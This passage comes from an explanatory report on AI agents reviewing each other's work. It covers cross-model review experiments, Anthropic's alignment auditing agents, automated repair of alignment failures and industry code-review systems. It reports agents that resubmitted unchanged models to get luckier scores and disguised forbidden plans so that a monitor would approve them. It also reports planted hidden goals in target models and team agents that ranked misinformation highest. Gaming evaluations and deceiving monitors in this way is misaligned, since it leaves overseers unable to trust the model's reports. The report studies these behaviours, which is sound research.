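The results differed between code and technical documents, which can't be seen from the average scores. On code, the fresh Claude session had the highest F1, 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. On technical documents, all six conditions with an outside model scored higher than all four with Claude. GPT-5.4 reached 42.1% and the fresh Claude session 24.5%.

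Song suggests that the model that wrote the code shares an understanding of its patterns, while another model brings different expectations to a document. That may be right, but the code results could also be explained by the scoring, which credited only planted errors. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of these than Claude did (40.0% against 36.7%), but its F1 score was lower because fewer of its reports matched a planted error (35.6% against 46.9%). Some of the unmatched reports may have described genuine faults. The difference on documents is larger and more consistent, although Song did not test either difference for significance.

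Using a different model is not enough if that model is weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google sells as a cheaper and lighter model, scored 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, no better than Claude reviewing in its original session. It reported little, with the highest precision of all the reviewers but some of the lowest recall. Its reviews without the request also accounted for 8 of the 14 failed calls. Even the 8.3-point gap between Flash and GPT-5.4, both with the request, would not be significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

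An outside model can also make false reports because it lacks knowledge that the author agent has. Song sorted the outside reviewers' false reports by keyword and attributed 187 of 1,995 to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool from the author model's world did not exist. A maintainer that trusted such a report would remove something that worked.

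In Song's study, seeing the original request made little difference to outside reviewers. Without it, F1 fell by 0.2 points for GPT-5.4 and rose by 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Flash, though Song did not test these differences for statistical significance. Context helped Farrag's reviewers much more, but Farrag had planted conflicts with decisions made in the conversation. Most of the errors in Song's study could in principle be found in the work itself, so reviewers had less need for the request.

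### How far to trust the comparison

All of these results come from one author, Song, who used Claude to plant the errors, write the analysis scripts and draft much of the text. Song doesn't have the raw output of the Claude reviews, only structured files that another Claude session wrote up. Song calls the remaining records unverified rather than clean. Nobody checked the automatic matching by hand, and a report that names the right line can count as a match even if it describes a different problem.

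Song chose the main comparison after the experiment, and it used the best pair from each group. Across the three runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude sessions found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The worst mixed pair found slightly more errors than the best Claude pair, but the pairs reuse the same runs, so they aren't separate replications. Song matched the number of calls but could not match token use, because the experiment recorded token counts only for the Gemini reviews.

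Tests on other material are inconclusive. In 12 news articles with 43 known errors, fresh Claude sessions found 55.8% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 76.7%, over three runs each. Together they found 86.0%, but that figure pools six reviews instead of three. Song also reanalysed published results in which early-2024 models judged whether 900 answers contained errors. One review from each of two models found only 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than two reviews by one model, well within the margin of error.

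### Different models, similar mistakes

Two studies from 2025 measured similarity on a much larger scale, using multiple-choice questions instead of open-ended reviews. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues analyzed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard and the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong.

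When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no direct relationship between them.

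This measure considers only cases in which both reviewers are already wrong, so it differs from the chance that both miss a fault, but it is still relevant to review. If an agent wrongly chooses B and its reviewer would also have chosen B, the reviewer approves the mistake. If the reviewer would have chosen C, it is also wrong, but it objects, and somebody may check again. Kim and colleagues confirmed the effect by using one model's answers to mark another's. Markers overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

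Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or when they were more accurate. On Helm, a shared company raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points, with a further rise when both were accurate. On Hugging Face, accuracy had a much smaller effect, and a shared company (6.6 points) or a shared base architecture (7.6 points) mattered more. Using a model from another company therefore helps somewhat, but two leading models may still make many of the same mistakes.

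Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply by being right. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, given the probabilities that each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they were as accurate as these two and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, chance agreement is 65.3%, because independent models would both be right 64% of the time and both pick the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 / 3). If the two models agree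 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A CAPA of zero means that they agree no more often than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, other models' written answers to 8,707 questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Excluding a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough to remove favouritism, because a similar model can also favour its answers.

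Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. This agrees with Kim and colleagues, but multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the similarity. Some wrong options look right to almost everyone, and when the answer key is mistaken, strong models will agree on a right answer that is marked wrong. Both studies used models that are now about two years old, and neither shows how often today's models would overlook the same faults in a long piece of code.

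A more capable reviewer can be the better choice even if its errors are more correlated with the author's. Suppose an author agent leaves half of all possible faults in its work, and a weak reviewer misses 60% of faults, independently of which ones the author left. Then 30% of possible faults get through (0.5 × 0.6). A strong reviewer that misses 20% of possible faults lets at most 20% through, even if the author left in every fault the reviewer misses. Independence matters mainly when the available reviewers are about equally good.

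### Reviewers in late 2026

AI reviewers have clearly become better at some kinds of checking. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a 2025 study, asked models to find 91 errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction, in 83 published papers. No model scored much above 21%. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California reported far higher scores in a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*.

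The team tested 15 general-purpose models on clinical trial reports with errors planted in the methods, such as a faulty way of assigning patients to groups. The Polish technology site Geekweek reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the weakest model found more than half. In 2008, human reviewers found 27% of the errors in the same papers.

The papers come from an experiment with reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and the reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the major ones. That is 29% to 33%, so the 27% figure may also include the minor errors.

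The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers in several ways. Nobody had asked them to list every error, and a reviewer who found one fatal flaw could recommend rejection and stop. Geekweek quotes Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, making this point and noting that a language model keeps looking. The models also benefited from later guidance on how to run and report trials, some of which was not yet in general use in 2008. Finally, the comparison sets the best of 15 models, at 96%, against the average of hundreds of people, at 27%.

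The models might also have seen the original papers in training. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* notes that the altered papers were versions of trials already in print. Rust's team therefore planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended, and gave the models no internet access. The best score was 99%, so memory can't be the main explanation.

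Bias in the scoring is a smaller concern. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a report on the Russian science site N + 1, names the judges as Fable 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic makes both, along with the winning model, and model judges tend to favour models like themselves. But they marked anonymised reviews against a fixed answer key, which leaves less room for bias. An OpenAI model also came within two points of the winner on the 2008 papers.

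King and Worthington (2026) make a fairer comparison with human reviewers in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They chose reviews by well-paid experts that journal editors and authors had judged unusually good, and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. However, they compared the quality of whole reviews, not the share of known errors that each reviewer found.

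Reviewers found a fifth of the errors in the 2025 study and nearly all of them in the test a little over a year later, but the two results are not directly comparable. The 2025 study used errors that real authors had made in many fields. The later test used planted errors of 14 known types, and clinical trials follow strict rules, so a model can go through a paper much as it would a checklist.

Where reviewers do score this highly, a second one can add little recall. If the first misses 4% of the errors, the second can raise recall by at most 4 percentage points, and probably by less, since the remaining errors are probably hard for both. False alarms become the larger problem. Geekweek reports that the models raised faults in 14% to 29% of cases where nobody had altered the paper. Two independent reviewers with those rates would raise at least one false alarm in 26% to 50% of such cases.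 Some of the alarms may have been justified, since the models also found conclusions in leading medical journals that went beyond the results. Somebody still has to check each alarm against the evidence before changing the work.

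## Separate researcher, critic and maintainer roles

The researcher, critic and maintainer in the sales example have different jobs, but if all three run on the same model, they differ only in what the developer gives them.

### What makes a role real

There are six things a role can have of its own. The table shows what each would add in the sales example.

| What the role has | What it allows |
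|---|---|
| Instructions | Looking for lost records instead of tidying the code |
| Information | Knowing that the company wants every sale counted |
| Tools | Opening the file and counting 1,000 records in and 960 out |
| Permissions | Changing the script but not the test it has to pass |
| A different model | Knowing a pandas default that the author agent overlooked |
| A veto | Stopping the $470,000 report from going out |

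A name such as "critic" provides only part of the first row. It may lead a model to write more about faults, but it doesn't give the agent access to files, the power to block a delivery, or authority over the other agents. Zou's complaint that agents compromise even when one of them is the known expert fits research from Emory and Stanford. The news site Infobae reports that in that research the problem got worse as teams grew.

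Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, came close to testing role names alone. They told one agent that it was a designer who responds with design suggestions, and another that it was a programmer who responds only with code in C. The task was to "write a mathematical game of Fibonacci". A script passed messages between them up to 10,000 times. Neither prompt mentioned a compiler or specified who decides when the program is finished.

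Of 12 pairs of models, only DeepSeek-R1 paired with a copy of itself wrote a correct game at the start and kept it to the end. Three other pairs started with a correct game, abandoned it after 3, 21 and 69 rounds, and never returned to it. The remaining eight never produced a correct game. Whenever a pair had a correct game, the programmer was the first to write it, and when a pair abandoned it, the designer had usually led the conversation to related topics. The roles were also unstable. In four pairs both agents designed, coded and tested, and in two others they swapped jobs after a while.

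Keeping to the roles did not guarantee success. Two pairs kept their roles clearly separate, and all of their C code compiled, but they never wrote the game. The pair that succeeded spent most of its conversation repeating itself.

Basu and colleagues didn't compare the pairs with an agent working alone, so their results don't show that one agent would have done better. They also used one vague task and open models that were small by 2026 standards. Still, the three pairs that lost a working program indicate that a designer told only to make suggestions will keep making them after the program works, unless some agent has the authority to accept the program.

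### A team with vetoes

The data-analysis system that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues run at Isotopes AI gives its critics that authority. It has more than 50 agents, and each piece of work goes through the same stages:

1. A planner decides which data the request needs, divides the work into steps and writes down the criteria that the result must meet.
2. The user approves the plan. Nothing runs before that.
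3. Writers produce code, and executors run it in a separate environment. The agents see summaries and sample rows, not the full data.
4. Critics check the code, the charts and the final output against the criteria. Any critic can veto, which sends the work back to the same team for another attempt under the same plan.
5. If the vetoes continue, the system goes back to the user for a new plan.

Ordinary software, not a language model, decides which agent acts next. Writers start on cheap models and move to stronger ones only after a critic rejects their work. These roles therefore differ in nearly every respect listed in the table above.

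In one example, the team had to match nine invoices from three suppliers against a company's expense records. The first version of the code would have produced normal-looking tables without invoice numbers for the healthcare supplier, dates for the telecoms supplier or amounts for the cloud supplier. The code critic kept rejecting the work until these fields were included, which took four rounds for the healthcare invoices and two for each of the others. A critic can catch this kind of silent loss, which also occurred in the sales script, only if somebody has thought of a criterion that covers it.

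Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report on 522 sessions with real users. The critics passed the work at the first attempt in 130 sessions and sent it back at least once in the other 392. The team of agents recovered 351 of those 392 sessions (89.5%): 337 after objections from the code critic, 7 after objections from the chart critic and 7 after objections from the output critic, which judges the final result as a whole. Users rejected the remaining 41. The paper's headline success rate of 92.1% is higher because it includes the 130 sessions that passed at the first attempt.

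Both figures depend on the assumption that every veto was justified. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues could not measure false alarms because they had no record of whether the rejected work was wrong. The figures also depend on users having noticed every remaining mistake, but a user who receives a tidy table adding up to $470,000 may well accept it. All five researchers work at the company that built the system, and nobody outside it has checked the figures.

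The comparison with a single agent used few trials. On the invoice task, which contained a $40 discrepancy, the single agent found the right answer in 6 of 10 trials and the team in 18 of 20. By Fisher's exact test, two equally accurate systems would differ at least this much about 14% of the time. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also asked the single agent to verify five correct answers, and it changed three to wrong ones. Because all five answers were correct, this test could show harm from self-checking but not benefit.

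The team and the single-agent baseline did not have equal compute. The team took 4.2 minutes on average and the single agent took one to two, so the single agent could have made two to four attempts in the same time. Extra attempts might not have closed the gap, because if each attempt is right 60% of the time and the attempts are independent, the majority of three is right only about 65% of the time. The team also had different models and a fixed procedure for checking the data, so the result doesn't show how much the separate roles contributed.

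In the 392 sessions with a veto, retries used 21.8% of the processing time and 38.6% of the credits charged to customers, adding about 63% to the cost of the first attempts. The 109 sessions that needed six or more extra rounds used 68% of the retry credits. These figures leave out the planner and the critics' first reading, so they understate how much more the team costs than one agent.

### Specialists with different tools

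Planting a fault and recording whether a specialist finds it is a cleaner test than counting vetoes. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind at Anthropic with three agents. Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The agents examined other models, called targets, in which researchers had planted unwanted behaviours.

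The investigator acted as a researcher. It could talk to the target, search the target's training data and use interpretability tools, which give information about a model's internals. Its task was to find the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret, an exercise Anthropic had earlier set for human teams. A single investigator succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings in a further agent loop raised the success rate to 42% without adding a new specialism.

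The second agent, the evaluator, started from a description of a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The red-teaming agent worked without a description. It held hundreds of probing conversations with a target in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them.

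These rates come from three different tasks, so they don't rank the agents. They do show how much an agent's results depend on what it has to work with, since the evaluator knew which behaviour to look for and the investigator did not. Unlike a person who has learned the answer, an agent can repeat the hidden-goal exercise from the same starting point, so Marks and colleagues could compare results with and without a particular tool. They found that the interpretability tools and the search of training data were essential to winning.

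The reported results support giving a reviewer good tools more than they support dividing the work, because they do not include one agent with all three sets of tools. The hidden-goal results may also be too favourable, because the researchers developed the investigator on the same exercise they used to test it. Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.

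Anthropic used the red-teaming agent in its pre-release assessment of Claude 4. Petri, a later open-source tool, automates a similar audit, in which an agent puts a target through difficult simulated situations over several turns. By August 2026, researchers were also using Petri to check repairs.

### Repairing a known failing

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could repair ten known failings of small open models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The paper calls the agents researchers, but they did a maintainer's job, because they knew the failing from the start and had to fix it.

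Four librarian agents first wrote a survey of earlier methods. Five repair agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting a fresh session for each attempt. In each attempt, the agent proposed a way to train the target model and described it in a short paper. One monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. A second monitor checked that the paper matched the code. Any edit to approved code needed a new approval. The target model was then trained for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and a separate evaluator scored the result.

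The repair agents and the code monitor both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the developers had to separate their roles in other ways. The repair agents could not see the test questions, and the operating system blocked all their access to one benchmark. The evaluator scored only methods that a monitor had approved.

For each benchmark, the evaluator worked out how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

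Share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

It then took the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 60% of the gap on each of two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly worsened the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

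For all ten failings, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents had never seen. Petri audits found less of the unwanted behaviour in almost every case. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The comparison with people is much weaker. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for seven of the failings from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people submitted each idea without seeing any results, while the agents could use each score to improve their next attempt. The agents' result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it overstates how good the method is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer one would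 let people revise their ideas too.

There is some evidence about which parts of the team helped. In tests on the tendency to agree with users, removing the librarians' survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the forum where agents shared results reduced it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each condition had only one run, and the two starting figures differ by six points, so chance could explain either drop.

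A check after the runs flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, which is a minimum because the check could count only the cheating it recognised. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it, but none of these plans reached the top three for its failing. A monitor that read only the papers would have been easier to fool than one that read the code.

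In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failings, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This suggests a maintainer can be somewhat weaker than the model it repairs. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on the same kind of audit used for the final result, so the score may overstate the improvement in ordinary use.

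All of this depended on failings that a benchmark could measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no such measure, and that agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Without such a measure, a maintainer could report a successful repair when the fault was still there.

### When no role has the whole problem

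In the repair experiment, every agent worked towards a score for the whole task. Teams that divide a task without an overall measure can overlook part of it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic and the MATS research programme studied this problem in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by giving 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model.

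In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The clients wanted help with:

- growing a social media app
- raising profits despite export controls
- cutting hospital costs
- influencing election sentiment
- selling painkillers
- earning more from bank loans
- downsizing a company
- raising a company's valuation before an acquisition
- opening a car plant
- offering interest-free credit

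Shen and colleagues based each request on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company or person. In the other two tasks, a software team built a news recommender and a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Every task set a business goal against an ethical one. In the news data, for example, false stories attracted more views than true ones. Language models graded the consultancy proposals, using a business rubric and an ethics rubric adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. For the software tasks, Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs and measured the results.

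The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's for Claude Opus 4.1 and the later Opus 4.5. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

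With Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business and worse on ethics than the single agent in all three settings. Infobae reports that in the bank loan task, the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it regarded this as predatory lending. It scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The team proposed a campaign aimed at customers in low-income areas and scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. Refusals like this explain only about a fifth of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. Human raters who did not know which system wrote each proposal also gave the teams lower ethics ratings.

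Shen and colleagues trace the gap to the way the teams divided the work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did them without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns by email, but the others ignored them and then left them out of later messages. The single agent received the same list of roles, with instructions to simulate a discussion among them, but it worked on the whole problem in one session.

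Peer review inside the software teams helped little. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one run of the news task, the team wrote in its documentation that the system would minimise misinformation, but one of its agents had written code that ranked the most misleading articles first. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for the single agent. This looks more like a coordination error than a deliberate choice of profit over ethics.

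With the later model, Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both became more ethical by about the same amount, so the gap did not change. Shen and colleagues found no clear overall gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send emails in the right format. The problem therefore depends heavily on the model and the task. Shen and colleagues did not test the stronger models released in 2026.

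Adding another reviewer may not solve the problem. Shen and colleagues report that simple fixes based on review did not close the gap. At Isotopes AI, the output critic comes closest to being responsible for the whole result, yet it led to a recovery in only 7 of the 48 sessions that got past the other critics. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues say the errors it missed often depended on something the user wanted but had not stated.

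A team could lose the undated sales in the same way. Suppose a project manager assigns the grouping to one agent and the tests to another, and tells neither that the company wants every sale counted. Both can do their work correctly and still produce a report that adds up to $470,000. To prevent this, the manager could require the report to add up to the $500,000 in the data file before it is delivered, and give a critic the file and the power to block any report that doesn't.

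## Peer review by agents in software and research work

Some software companies now have agents review tens of thousands of code changes a month, and in late 2026 hundreds of research agents spent 12 weeks reviewing one another's studies. The records of these reviews cover far more work than the experiments with planted errors, but they are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many faults the work contained.

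### One change through Cloudflare's system

Engineers at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, often waited hours for a colleague to review a code change. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the agents that now review changes first. The company had earlier tried giving one model the changed lines and asking it to find bugs, but the model returned vague suggestions and invented syntax errors. Cloudflare then divided the work among specialized agents.

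Suppose an engineer there submits the sales script and its tests, 150 lines in total. Ordinary software removes files that don't need review, such as lists of library versions, and decides how many agents to use. A change of up to 10 lines gets a coordinator and one general reviewer, and a change of up to 100 lines gets four agents. Longer changes like this one get the full team, and so does any change that touches security files.

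The coordinator runs on one of the strongest models available to the company, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. It launches up to seven reviewers on cheaper models, each in its own session. The reviewers cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and the file of project instructions that coding agents read. Each reviewer reads the parts of the change that concern it and can search the rest of the code. Its prompt lists what to report and what to ignore, such as security risks that depend on unlikely conditions in the security reviewer's case.

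The reviewers label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. The coordinator merges duplicates, corrects severity labels, and drops findings that look speculative or wrong. It reads the source code when it is unsure. It then posts a single comment with a decision. Any critical finding blocks the change. Several warnings that form a pattern make the system withdraw its approval, but one warning does not.

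The sales script could easily pass review. The code quality reviewer might notice that grouping drops records with blank dates, but the reviewers Cloudflare describes read and search code and don't run it on a company's sales data. The coordinator might therefore discard the point as speculation. Even if it kept the point as a warning, the system would still approve the change with a comment.

When the engineer submits a new version, the coordinator receives its earlier comment and repeats every finding still unfixed. It accepts "won't fix" as an answer. If the engineer disagrees with a finding, the coordinator reads the reasons and either closes the point or argues back.

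The system stops a reviewer's session if it produces no output for 60 seconds, and gives most reviewers five minutes to finish. If a model's provider is overloaded, the system switches to an older model of the same family. It doesn't switch for problems that another model would share, such as a change too long for the context window. If the coordinator fails because of an overload, the system retries it with a different model. The time limit keeps one slow reviewer from holding up the others, but presumably some reviews go ahead without that reviewer's findings, though Cloudflare doesn't say how many.

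Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average review cost $1.19. Each change went through 2.7 reviews on average, so the cost per change was about $3.25. These costs exclude the model Kimi K2.5, which Cloudflare runs on its own platform and counts as free.

The reviews produced 159,103 findings, and Cloudflare's breakdown by reviewer covers 145,207 of them. The breakdown omits the general reviewer that handles small changes, which may explain the difference.

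| Reviewer | Findings | Critical | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 74,898 | 6,460 | 8.6% |
| Documentation | 26,432 | 155 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 14,615 | 65 | 0.4% |
| Security | 11,985 | 484 | 4.0% |
| Engineering rules | 9,654 | 224 | 2.3% |
| Agent instructions | 6,878 | 18 | 0.3% |
| Releases | 745 | 19 | 2.6% |

Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, but by its own counts the code quality reviewer's share was twice as high. The company describes the system's accuracy as impressive without publishing how many findings were correct. Because the coordinator repeats unfixed findings in each new review, the total may include some faults several times.

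Engineers can force an approval by commenting "break glass", and they did so on 0.6% of changes. This low rate is weak evidence that the reviews are accurate, since a system that leans towards approval rarely gives anyone a reason to override it. Cloudflare doesn't present the agents as a replacement for human reviewers. The agents struggle to judge whether a change suits the overall design, whether it breaks other systems, and whether it will fail only under particular timing.

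### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic announced a similar product in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) and was already using it on nearly every change to its own code. The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs* gives the company's main figures from March 2026. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the system. The agents reported problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A review cost $15 to $25 on average and, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*, took about 20 minutes.

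Two examples in eWeek's *Anthropic Introduces ‘Code Review’ to Catch Coding Mistakes Early* suggest that some of these comments were valuable. One concerned a change that would have stopped users from logging in. In the other, from early customer TrueNAS, the agents found an older bug, near the code under review, that erased stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised.

The percentages are harder to assess because they are company figures without a control group. Code output per engineer had tripled over the previous year, and the code changes may have contained more faults than before. The increase from 16% to 54% means that reviewers commented more often, but it doesn't measure what share of the faults they caught before or after. The 1% figure depends on engineers marking bad comments, because a bad comment that they ignore counts as correct.

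A review costs at least 12 times Cloudflare's average. Neither company has published its reviewers' recall, so readers can't tell whether the more expensive reviews detect more faults.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how the team reviews its code, about 90% of which Claude writes. Before anyone submits a change, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the change in a fresh session. After submission, several agents look for bugs in parallel and other agents vote on each finding. A separate review covers security. Unresolved findings from either review block the change. A classifier then determines, based on risk, whether zero, one or two people must approve it. In the product sold to customers, review findings neither approve nor block changes, according to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation.

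Anthropic releases new features to its own employees first, behind a flag, a switch that can quickly turn a feature off. From June to September 2026, the number of changes added to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%.

This is encouraging, but review is only one possible cause. Newer models may have written better code, and employees may have started switching off faulty features with a flag instead of reverting them. The number of reverted changes may not have fallen. If the team merged exactly twice as many changes and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, it reverted 20% more changes than before (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

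### A second model on changes Claude had passed

Every reviewer in Anthropic's account is a Claude model. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026), a developer who blogs under that name, objects that several copies of Claude may vote the same way because they share a blind spot. The evidence is a log of paddo's own projects, where Codex, Grok or Gemini sometimes reviewed a change after Claude had. Claude then checked the new findings against the code and rejected about a quarter of them.

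The log contains 51 such second reviews from between 20 September and 27 October 2026. In 29 of them (57%), the second model found at least one serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out. Another let a user read someone else's files.

Some of the 51 reviews were of the same change, so the 57% of reviews that found a serious bug is not the share of changes in which a second model would find one. The 29 reviews that found a serious bug covered only about 10 changes, and 12 of them were of one large change. A faulty change also gets more reviews than a sound one, because the developer repairs it and asks for another review. If nine sound changes get one review each, and one faulty change gets nine reviews that each find a serious bug, then half of the 18 reviews find a serious bug although only one change in ten had any.

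The log also has no control. Paddo ran Claude's reviews at medium effort, so another Claude review at a higher setting might have found some of the same bugs. Some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs may have been new. Song's experiment had such a control, and pairing two models was not significantly better than using the stronger one twice. Paddo acknowledges most of these weaknesses and calls the figures a signal, not a benchmark.

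Paddo's repeated runs are better evidence of a shared blind spot. On one past change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another, no company's model succeeded. These are selected examples, so they show that such blind spots exist but not how common they are.

### Faults that nobody reported

A review log contains only the faults that reviewers noticed, so Cloudflare's counts don't show how many critical faults its reviewers missed.

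Anthropic has published an example of a fault that such a log would not show. According to a postmortem quoted by the software company Tenki, a bug in how a product stored the model's earlier thinking "passed multiple human and automated code reviews". It also passed several kinds of test and a period of use by employees. The records for that change would have looked just like those for a sound one until users were affected.

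Later incidents can reveal some of what reviewers missed. Paddo reports that the Claude Code team turns each past incident into a test case for its reviewers and keeps a change to them only if it raises their score. This is a sensible way to improve the reviewers, but it covers only faults that caused visible trouble. A sales report with a total that is $30,000 too low, for example, might never cause an incident.

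A team could try to estimate the missing faults from the overlap between two reviewers, as biologists estimate fish populations by catching, marking and recatching fish. If one reviewer finds a faults, another finds b, and c are on both lists, then independent reviewers would imply

Total faults ≈ (a × b) / c.

Song's planted errors show how far too low this estimate can be. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 on both lists, which gives an estimate of 102. There were actually 150. The models found 85 between them, so they missed 65, while the formula implies they missed only 17. Errors that are hard for both models barely affect the overlap, and the estimate leaves most of them out.

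Planting faults in a working system is a more reliable approach. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), agents write tools for analysing data from space telescopes. Each new tool must pass automatic checks and then a review by another agent. The researchers inserted defects into copies of the toolkit, including six that the automatic checks could not detect. When they removed the reviewing agent, most of the defects got through. They also compared eight models as the reviewer. Of the 308 rejections, 295 named the actual defect, so the reviewers were not just rejecting everything.

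### From bug report to repair

*When Your Agent's Agent Finds a Bug* (Bob, 2026) describes a repair that began with another agent's report. Bob is an AI agent, and the post is its own account. Bob and an agent called Gordon run on separate machines but use the same underlying software, gptme.

At the start of each run, gptme gives the agent a summary of its project. One command in that step listed the changed files and also printed every changed line. Gordon's project contained large data files, so the command produced 409 kilobytes of text, which made the prompt too long for the model. For more than six hours, every run that Gordon started on its own failed.

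Gordon traced the problem to one line of code, repaired its own copy and sent Bob three messages within 90 seconds. In the first, Gordon named the line and proposed a shorter command. In the second, it explained why a list of file names was enough. In the third, it pointed out that the same fault existed in a template for new agents, and said the agents should share one copy of these scripts.

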